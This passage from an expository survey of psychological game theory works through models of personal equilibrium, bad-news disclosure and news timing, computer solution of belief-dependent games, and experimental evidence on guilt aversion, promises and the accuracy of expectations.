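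The result depends heavily on how onlookers would interpret colours that nobody wears. If they took a colour at face value, she could wear 0.6, lose 0.16 on each count, and do better than by conforming. Requiring expectations to be correct doesn't determine how onlookers would interpret these colours, since there is no behaviour for the interpretation to match.

This norm works through a person's own reputation, so PSPE can't represent it. Modeling it requires updated beliefs, and therefore an equilibrium concept closer to psychological sequential equilibrium.

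### When the price is part of the plan

In Kőszegi and Rabin's personal equilibrium, the relevant expectation is the player's own. Their shopper, who compares what she gets and pays with what she expected, was willing to follow through on either a plan to buy or a plan not to buy when a pair of shoes cost slightly more than they were worth to her. To find every price at which this happens, suppose that an item is worth 100 to her, that she knows its price *p* in advance, and that she gives gains a weight of 1 and losses a weight of 3.

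| What she expected | Payoff from buying | Payoff from not buying |
|---|---|---|
| To buy | 100 − *p* | *p* − 300 |
| Not to buy | 200 − 4*p* | 0 |

If she expected to buy but doesn't, she gains *p* for the money she had expected to spend and loses 300 for going without an item worth 100. If she expected not to buy but does, she gets the ordinary surplus of 100 − *p*, gains another 100 for the unexpected item, and loses 3*p* for the unexpected expense.

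If she planned to buy, she does so as long as 100 − *p* is at least *p* − 300, so at any price up to 200. If she planned not to buy, she keeps to that as long as 200 − 4*p* is at most 0, so at any price from 50 upward. Between 50 and 200, both plans are self-fulfilling. She would carry out a plan to buy at either 80 or 120, though she would be glad to have made it at 80 and sorry at 120.

The range exists because she weights losses and gains differently. With a gain weight *g* and a loss weight *l*, it runs from 100(1 + g)/(1 + l) to 100(1 + l)/(1 + g). If the weights are equal, both limits are 100, and she buys whenever the item is worth more than it costs.

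With the same payoffs, a seller can get the buyer to pay more by leading her to expect a bargain. Suppose she went to the shop sure that the item would cost 40, and finds a higher price *p*. Buying now gives her 100 − *p* − 3(*p* − 40), and leaving gives her 40 − 300, so she buys at any price up to 120. If she had not expected to buy anything, she would have paid no more than 50. The higher price has to surprise her, however. If the shop raised the price regularly, she would come to expect it, because correct expectations would have to include the higher price.

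Personal equilibrium uses the same test as PSPE but is a related concept, not an instance of it. Its payoff depends on the player's belief about herself, while GPS's hierarchies begin with beliefs about other people. In *Psychological Game Theory*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2019) describe a rational plan of this kind as an "intra-personal equilibrium".

If the shopper can choose among self-fulfilling plans, she will plan to buy only at prices below 100. She then behaves like someone who feels no losses, so a record of her purchases at known prices would not reveal her loss aversion. The prediction is also the same if her expectation adjusts to her final decision, because she would then compare 100 − *p* with 0, and no range of prices would have two solutions. Battigalli and Dufwenberg note in their survey that earlier models of disappointment, by David Bell and by Graham Loomes and Robert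 Sugden, use a reference point that depends on the actual choice in this way.

Reference points can also leave a person with no plan she is willing to follow unless she randomizes. The survey gives a disappointment model in which people tolerate small shortfalls from what they expected. Suppose someone chooses between a sure 0.5 and a bet that pays 2 or 0 with equal probability. A shortfall of up to 0.5 doesn't bother her, but each unit beyond that lowers her payoff by 4. If she plans to take the sure amount, losing the bet would leave her only 0.5 short, so she would rather bet, for an average of 1. If she plans to bet, she expects 1. Losing would then lower her payoff by 2, which brings the value of the bet down to 0, while the sure amount falls short by a tolerable 0.5, so she would rather take the sure amount. The only plan she is willing to follow is to bet with probability 1/2, which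 makes both options worth 0.5.

### Telling someone bad news

The next group of models concerns people who care about what they learn, even when they can't act on it. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy's *The supply of information by a concerned expert* (2004) is one example. Hal, the doctor who cares about his patient's anxiety as well as her health, is a concerned expert.

If only uncertainty made Gwen, the patient, anxious, Hal could tell her everything. His problem is harder if she fears the illness itself. Suppose Gwen initially thinks she has a 20% chance of being seriously ill, and her fear is 100π² when she thinks the probability is π. Hal has the test result and can show it to her. Her fear would stay at 4 if he always kept quiet, but would average 20 if he always told her, since it would be 100 one time in five and 0 otherwise. So he would like to keep quiet.

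But if the result is clear, Hal will want to show it to Gwen, because that reduces her fear from 4 to 0. Gwen can work this out, so when he says nothing, she concludes that the result was bad, and her fear rises to 100. Because Hal reassures healthy patients, his silence reveals the bad news to sick ones, unless he can arrange not to see the result. His payoff depends on Gwen's belief after the conversation, so PSPE is again too narrow.

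Duraj and He (2019), in *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News*, consider news that can arrive in several pieces. In each period, a person's payoff depends on the change in how much she expects to enjoy the final result. They assume diminishing sensitivity, so good news pleases her more in two small pieces than in one large one, and bad news also hurts more in two pieces. In one of their examples, a rise of *x* in her expected enjoyment adds √x to her payoff and a fall of *x* subtracts λ√x, where λ is at least 1 and measures loss aversion.

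They illustrate the effect with a televised debate. Candidate A loses after a single gaffe and wins if there is none. Divide the debate into two halves, and suppose A gets through each without a gaffe with probability 1/2. A's chance of winning begins at 25%, rises to 50% after a clean first half, and ends at 0 or 100%. With winning worth 1 and λ = 1, the expected payoffs from news are:

| | Watching live | Reading the result the next day |
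|---|---|---|
| A's supporter | 0 | −0.16 |
| B's supporter | 0 | 0.16 |

A's supporter gets good news in pieces and bad news all at once, so she watches live to "celebrate the small victories". B's supporter would get bad news in pieces, so he waits for the result. He waits for any λ of at least 1, and with these numbers she watches live up to a λ of about 4. Without diminishing sensitivity, Kőszegi and Rabin's version of the theory would predict that both supporters prefer to learn the result all at once. Theories in which people enjoy suspense and surprise predict that neither does.

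Duraj and He then add a sender who knows the result, wants the receiver to be as happy as possible, and can send any message. Suppose the result is bad, and the receiver, who will learn the truth tomorrow, thinks good and bad results are equally likely. An honest message today lowers her utility by 0.71λ, where λ measures her loss aversion. A lie that she believes raises it by 0.71 today and lowers it by λ tomorrow. With λ = 1, the total change is −0.29 if the sender lies and −0.71 if the sender tells the truth. A benevolent sender would therefore lie, so the receiver has no reason to believe good news. Duraj and He prove that when loss aversion is low, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs as one in which the messages convey no information.

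Strong loss aversion makes false hope more painful and can restore the sender's credibility. In the example, this happens once λ reaches about 2.41. With λ = 3, there is an equilibrium in which the sender always sends good news if the result is good and sends it 28% of the time if the result is bad. Good news then raises the receiver's confidence from 50% to 78%. A sender with a bad result is indifferent between truth and false hope because both yield −2.12. If the result is good, the receiver gets the good news in two pieces worth 0.53 and 0.47, which together exceed the 0.71 she would get from a single piece.

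When there are more periods, each piece of good news in an equilibrium with gradual good news is larger than the last, for a class of payoff functions that includes this one. As the receiver becomes more optimistic, it takes more false hope to keep a sender with a bad result indifferent. This also limits the number of informative messages, however many periods there are.

In these models, the sender's strategy must be optimal after every message, as in a PSPE. But the payoff contains the receiver's beliefs at successive moments, because nothing would count as news if it contained only the ex-ante probability.

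### Solving psychological games by computer

Computer scientists have begun to automate these calculations. PRISM-games is a program that checks the behaviour of systems with several decision-makers and random events. *Expectation vs. Reality* extends it so that payoffs can include the probabilities of actions.

For a game with simultaneous moves, the program goes through every combination of supports, where a player's support is the set of actions she uses with positive probability. For each combination, it requires that every action in a player's support give her the same payoff and that no other action give her more. Beliefs are correct in equilibrium, so the unknown probabilities also represent the beliefs. A numerical solver then looks for the solution with the highest total payoff. The method suits only small games, because two players have 9 combinations of supports with two actions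 each but over a million with ten actions each.

In one test case from GPS, an applicant submits a proposal that goes to one of two reviewers at random. The first reviewer prefers to accept if she thinks the applicant is confident enough, and the second always rejects. There are three equilibria, in which the first reviewer accepts with probability 0, 1/3 or 1 and the applicant's payoff is 0, −8/9 or −1 respectively. His payoff falls as the chance of acceptance rises, because the confidence that persuades the first reviewer makes rejection by the second more painful.

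Psychological payoffs also make it harder to find the best equilibrium. In another example, the only player with a choice is indifferent between two actions, so playing the first with any probability is an equilibrium. The other player's payoff is highest when that probability is 0.45. In an ordinary game with one active player, checking the two pure strategies would be enough.

For games with several stages, the program requires beliefs to be *local*, meaning that the payoff in a state may depend only on the expected actions in that state. Backward induction then works again, with a small psychological game to solve in each state. The solutions are PSPEs, but only of a narrow class of games. The restriction excludes Nina and Sam's embarrassing question, the regret game and the model of offensive speech, because their payoffs depend on behaviour in other states.

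The trust game with guilt does qualify, because Bob's guilt depends on the expected probability of his own action. We can solve his decision by itself, which gives the three familiar values of α, and then work out what Ann does in each case. But backward induction has to carry one of these solutions forward, and the program selects the one with the highest total payoff in that state. Sharing for certain (2 + 2) and grabbing for certain (0 + 4) both give a total of 4. The rule for ties favours the player with the lowest number, so the prediction would depend on how the modeller numbered the players. If Ann is player 1, the rule selects sharing, and she trusts Bob. If Bob is player 1, it selects grabbing, and she declines, leaving them with a total of 2.

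Local beliefs also rule out sequential reciprocity, where the response to an offer depends on how kind the offer was. *Expectation vs. Reality* therefore treats its ultimatum game as if both players moved at once. The drawback is that subgame perfection no longer applies. With selfish players, the simultaneous game has an equilibrium in which the proposer makes a fair offer and the responder plans to reject a greedy one, although a selfish responder would never carry out that plan.

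The most developed case studies concern traffic. A pedestrian decides whether to cross illegally in front of a car, and the car either slows down or keeps its speed. Let *c* be the probability of crossing, *s* the probability of slowing down, and μ the strength of the pedestrian's fear of a penalty. When expectations are correct, the payoffs simplify to:

| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Car slows down | 2*c* |
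| Car keeps its speed | 2(1 − *c*) |
| Pedestrian waits | 2(1 − *s*) |
| Pedestrian crosses | 2*s* − μ*c* |

There is always an equilibrium in which the car keeps its speed and the pedestrian waits. When μ = 2, there is also a mixed equilibrium in which the pedestrian crosses half the time and the car slows down three quarters of the time. When μ = 5, only the first equilibrium exists. With the payoffs in the table, the change occurs at μ = 4. Below that value, as fear increases, the pedestrian in the mixed equilibrium still crosses half the time, but the car slows down more often, with probability 1/2 + μ/8.

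A second study concerns a cyclist who meets either an autonomous vehicle or a human driver. An earlier model treated the share of autonomous vehicles as given. In this one, "nature" is a player that picks the vehicle's type and gets the same payoff either way, and the cyclist's payoffs depend on the expected share. The program finds new equilibria in which 14 out of 17 vehicles are autonomous and the cyclist gives way. Neither road user chooses this share, and 14/17 is the share at which a vehicle is indifferent between going and stopping when the cyclist yields, so the result shouldn't be read as a traffic forecast. The cyclist's payoffs also count the share twice, once as an expectation and once as the chance of meeting each type.

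The last study repeats the pedestrian crossing up to ten times. Because beliefs must be local, the model tracks the past with two counters, one for how often the car has slowed down and one for how often the pedestrian has waited. An attention parameter sets the chance that a counter registers the latest action. The largest version has 506 states and takes about a minute to solve. With more attention, the pedestrian crosses less often on average, and the car slows down less often. These averages come from ten runs in which the program picked an equilibrium at random in every state, so they depend on this random selection as well as on the payoffs.

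## Do experiments support payoffs that depend on beliefs?

A model built on PSPE assumes that people's payoffs depend on beliefs and that those beliefs are correct. If the game has several equilibria, the model also allows for different groups to settle on different ones. Economists have tested the assumption about payoffs many times, mostly by looking for guilt, and their results conflict. The same experiments show how accurate people's expectations are, though that was not their main purpose. None of the experiments below tests whether different groups settle on different equilibria.

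### The lost wallet

Dufwenberg and Gneezy (1996), in *Efficiency, Reciprocity, and Expectations in an Experimental Game*, had 60 pairs of students in Tilburg play a game modelled on finding a wallet, where the finder can keep the cash or hand the wallet in and hope for a reward. The first player could either take *x* guilders, leaving the second with nothing, or let the second player divide 20 guilders between the two of them. The value of *x* was 4, 7, 10, 13 or 16, depending on the session.

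The second players chose how much to give back before they knew whether the first player had left the money. They then guessed the average amount that first players who left it expected to get back, and earned more for a better guess. If guilt matters, people with higher guesses should give more, and they did, with a correlation of 0.33. The size of *x* had no detectable effect on how much they gave back. This surprised Dufwenberg and Gneezy, because leaving 13 guilders seems kinder than leaving 4, so someone who cares about reciprocity should give back more. The abstract of the published version, *Measuring Beliefs in an Experimental Lost Wallet Game* (2000), reports the same two findings.

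The simplest guilt formula predicts a much stricter pattern than a correlation of 0.33. As in the taxi example, each person should give either exactly what she thinks the other player expects or nothing. In the raw data, 16 of the 60 second players gave exactly the amount they had guessed and 12 gave nothing. The other 32 did neither, and 17 of them gave more than their guess. Uncertainty may explain some of these choices, since a guilt-prone player who isn't sure what the other expects might add a little to be safe.

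### Promises

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied a trust game with 230 pairs of students in Santa Barbara. In the main version, each player gets $5 if the first mover stays out. If she goes in, the second mover can keep $14 and leave her nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives her $12 five times out of six. If she gets nothing, she can't tell which he chose.

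Rolling gives her $10 on average. If he thinks she expected him to roll with probability τ, and his sensitivity to guilt is γ, not rolling is worth 14 − 10γτ to him. He therefore rolls if γτ is above 0.4. After choosing, the second movers guessed the average guess of the first movers who had gone in:

| Treatment | Second movers who rolled | Average guess of those who rolled | Average guess of those who did not |
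|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 44% | 54% | 40% |
| Second mover could write to first | 67% | 73% | 45% |
| First mover could write to second | 39% | 70% | 50% |

Second movers who rolled thought the first movers expected more of them, as guilt predicts. Letting the second mover write a message raised the share of pairs in which the first mover went in and the second rolled from 20% to 50%. Charness and Dufwenberg point out that this would be hard to explain by reciprocity, because going in is less generous when the first mover believes a promise to roll.

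Promises had a much larger effect on behaviour than on measured beliefs. When second movers could write, 79% of those who made a promise rolled, compared with 33% of those who did not, but the two groups' average guesses were 63% and 55%. By a rough calculation from Charness and Dufwenberg's regression of rolling on guesses, this 8-point difference in guesses would raise the rate of rolling from 33% to about 41%. The rest of the gap could arise because people dislike breaking their word, or because those who already meant to roll were more willing to promise it. It could also reflect poor measurement of beliefs, because second movers were asked about first movers in general, not the one who had received their promise.

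Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, separated the effects of promises and expectations by giving some players a new partner after they had exchanged messages. Only the player who had made the promise learned of the switch. That player could still feel guilty about disappointing the new partner's expectations, but had not promised the new partner anything. According to Battigalli and Dufwenberg, Vanberg's results supported a preference for keeping promises that does not depend on beliefs, and later studies have found evidence for and against it.

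### The false-consensus problem

People tend to assume that others are like them, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. This can make guesses correlate with generosity even without any guilt. Suppose half the second movers always share and half always grab, whatever anyone expects. The sharers think 60% of people share and assume that first movers think so too, while the grabbers put both figures at 40%. The sharers' guesses would then be 20 points higher, although nobody's guess affected what they did. The gap in Charness and Dufwenberg's treatment without messages was about 15 points.

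Bauer and Wolff (2018), in *Biases in Beliefs*, found that people show this bias when they think about what everybody else, or some unspecified person, is doing. Both guilt experiments asked about the average of a group, and that wording may have encouraged the bias.

*Testing Guilt Aversion*, by Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007; journal version 2010), avoided the problem by telling second movers what their partners expected. The partners had guessed how generous the second movers would be without knowing that the experimenters would pass the guesses on, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The experiments involved 455 students in Sweden and Norway and used three games: a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with another; a trust game, in which the second mover can return part of an investment; and Charness and Dufwenberg's game, without messages.

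| Game | Pairs analysed | Correlation between the partner's guess and generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | −0.08 |
| Trust game | 88 | 0.09 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg's game | 44 | −0.07 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. In the last game, those who rolled had seen an average guess of 42%, compared with 46% for those who didn't, so the earlier gap had disappeared. Each sample is fairly small, and the trust game alone is compatible with a correlation as high as 0.29. But if we pool the three results, ignoring the differences between the games, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.14 to 0.13, well below the figure from the lost wallet game.

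Battigalli and Dufwenberg call the design clever but see a drawback. The second mover learns that the experimenters kept something from his partner, so he may wonder what they are keeping from him. He may also feel no obligation to meet one stranger's guess, even if he would feel guilty about disappointing an expectation he thought reasonable.

### People who like to surprise

An average close to zero could also come from opposite reactions that largely cancel out. Someone who enjoys surprising others may give less when they expect more, because pleasantly surprising them becomes harder. Suppose she gains 0.4 for each token by which she exceeds her partner's expectation and loses 0.8 for each token by which she falls short. If she thinks her current contribution is equally likely to be above or below that expectation, another token is worth 0.6 to her, before counting its cost. If she then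 learns that her partner expects more, so that the chance of falling short rises to 75%, another token is worth 0.7, and she has reason to give more. If the two weights were reversed, the value of another token would instead fall from 0.6 to 0.5, and she would have reason to give less.

Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2016), in *Public goods games and psychological utility*, describe a dictator experiment by Kiryl Khalmetski and colleagues (2015) that looked for both reactions. Each dictator chose a gift for every guess the recipient might have made, so the experimenters could see how the same person responded to different expectations. The overall correlation between guesses and gifts was again close to zero, but 54% of the dictators responded significantly to the guesses. Of the dictators with a clear response, about 70% gave more when the recipient expected more, and about 30% gave less.

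If everyone who responded did so equally strongly, those shares would still produce a positive average response, about a fifth of a typical guilt-averse person's. An effect of that size would be hard to detect in samples like those of Ellingsen and colleagues. The responses would cancel completely only if people who like to surprise reacted more strongly than guilt-averse people.

Dhami and colleagues used the same method in a public goods game with 222 students in Qingdao. Two partners each had 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project, which benefited both but cost the contributor more than she got back. Among those whose contributions depended significantly on the partner's guess, 95% gave more when the guess was higher. The overall correlation between guess and contribution was 0.47 when only one partner learned the other's guess, and 0.43 when both learned each other's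 guesses and knew that they both had.

Asking someone to respond to 21 possible guesses in a row may suggest to her that the guesses ought to matter. But higher guesses still led to larger contributions in a second experiment, where each person saw at most one guess. People may still have been matching the contribution they expected from their partner instead of trying not to disappoint her, since a partner who expects a large contribution may be planning to make one too. Matching isn't possible in a dictator game, because the recipient has nothing to contribute.

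### Evidence that does not depend on stated beliefs

In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) tested guilt against inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs, by changing the first mover's payoff while keeping the second mover's the same. According to the working paper version, this should make second movers either more or less willing to share, depending on which motive is stronger. When Stringhi doubled the first mover's initial allocation, the frequency of sharing fell from 44.1% to 20.3%, as inequity aversion predicts. But second movers also thought that first movers expected less sharing, so weaker guilt could explain part of the fall.

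Some of the best evidence for payoffs that depend on beliefs concerns reputation. In the game where people privately roll a die and report the result, honest people would report each number from 0 to 5 about 17% of the time. Battigalli and Dufwenberg cite results from Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi in which 35% reported 5 and 25% reported 4. Some people therefore seem to have lied without claiming the maximum. When Uri Gneezy and colleagues let the audience see the actual roll, reports moved towards either the truth or the largest possible lie. A modest lie is useful only if it makes the audience less suspicious, so it is useless when they know the roll. These results support payoffs that depend on beliefs, but they don't show that payoffs depend on the initial beliefs that PSPE uses.

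### How accurate are people's expectations?

On average, people often predict one another quite well:

| Experiment | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lost wallet, share of the 20 guilders returned | 30% | 32% |
| Charness and Dufwenberg, no messages, $5 for staying out | 41% | 44% |
| The same with messages from the second mover | 59% | 67% |
| No messages, $7 for staying out | 33% | 25% |
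| The same with messages from the second mover | 57% | 49% |
| Ellingsen and colleagues, dictator game | 32% | 24% |
| Ellingsen and colleagues, trust game | 41% | 43% |
| Ellingsen and colleagues, Charness and Dufwenberg's game | 43% | 61% |

A PSPE requires every player's belief to be correct, not just the average belief. In the lost wallet session where *x* was 13, first players' guesses ranged from 0 to 9 guilders. In Charness and Dufwenberg's treatment without messages, the second movers who rolled and those who didn't disagreed by 15 points about the same average, so they can't all have been right. These tests for guilt wouldn't work if everyone held the same correct belief, because there would be no differences in guesses to compare with behaviour.

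Charness and Dufwenberg say they were testing for guilt, not for correct beliefs, and they think it would be "a bit extreme" to expect accurate predictions from strangers who play once. Battigalli and Dufwenberg share this doubt. They expect repeated play to lead to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which beliefs need only be consistent with what players have observed.

The lost wallet data also allow a check on forward induction, the argument that trusting someone reveals high expectations. Of the eighteen first players who left 7, 10 or 13 guilders on the table, only two expected to get more back and twelve expected less, so leaving the money did not show that they hoped to profit. The second players don't seem to have drawn that conclusion either. In the sessions where the amount was 13 or 16 guilders, only one of the 24 second players guessed that the first players who left the money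 expected at least that much back, and that second player gave nothing.

Equilibrium requires people to hold correct beliefs and to choose the best action given those beliefs. Wolff and Folli (2024) found that people chose the best action given their beliefs only about 68% of the time in a game with four actions, and giving them more information didn't raise the rate. That is much higher than the 25% expected from random choice, but stated beliefs and monetary payoffs still don't explain many of the choices.

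### Could a group move to another equilibrium?

In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, letting second movers send messages raised the share of them who rolled from 44% to 67%. Both rates could be equilibria of the same game if people differ in their sensitivity to guilt, γ. When everyone expects a rate of 44%, people want to roll if their γ is above 0.4/0.44, or about 0.9; when everyone expects 67%, it only has to be above 0.6. So if 44% of people have a γ above 0.9 and 67% have one above 0.6, both expectations would be self-fulfilling, and the messages may have moved the group from one equilibrium to the other. But a dislike of breaking promises could produce the same rates in a game with only one equilibrium.

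To tell these explanations apart, researchers could show some groups a record of mostly rolling and others a record of mostly not rolling, then have every group play the same game without messages for many rounds with changing partners. They would check whether the groups' rates of rolling stayed different, and whether separately measured sensitivities to guilt predicted the rate each group settled on. Charness and Dufwenberg suggest part of this design, revealing the second movers' choices after each round so that beliefs can converge on actual play. Measuring those beliefs during the game could affect the result, since Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, showed that asking for beliefs can change how people play a repeated game.

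A direct test of PSPE would also have to cover choices that play never reaches. The strategy method already collects these choices by asking people in advance what they would do at each point. When *x* was 16 in the lost wallet game, 11 of the 12 first players took the money, but the experimenters still learned that the second players would have given back 5.75 guilders on average. With separate measurements of guilt, experimenters could check whether plans like these are optimal, as PSPE requires.

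Battigalli and Dufwenberg say that the strategy method, in which people commit to their responses in advance, should work for guilt but may miss emotions that arise only when something actually happens. They report that Chiara Aina and colleagues found that people rejected greedy offers more often when responding to a real offer than when committing in advance.

None of these experiments tests the full definition of PSPE. The guilt experiments also do not cover payoffs that depend on behaviour in a different state, as in Eliaz and Spiegler's model of offensive speech. In each guilt experiment, the expectation that might affect a player's payoff is about that player's own choice in the situation he or she faces.
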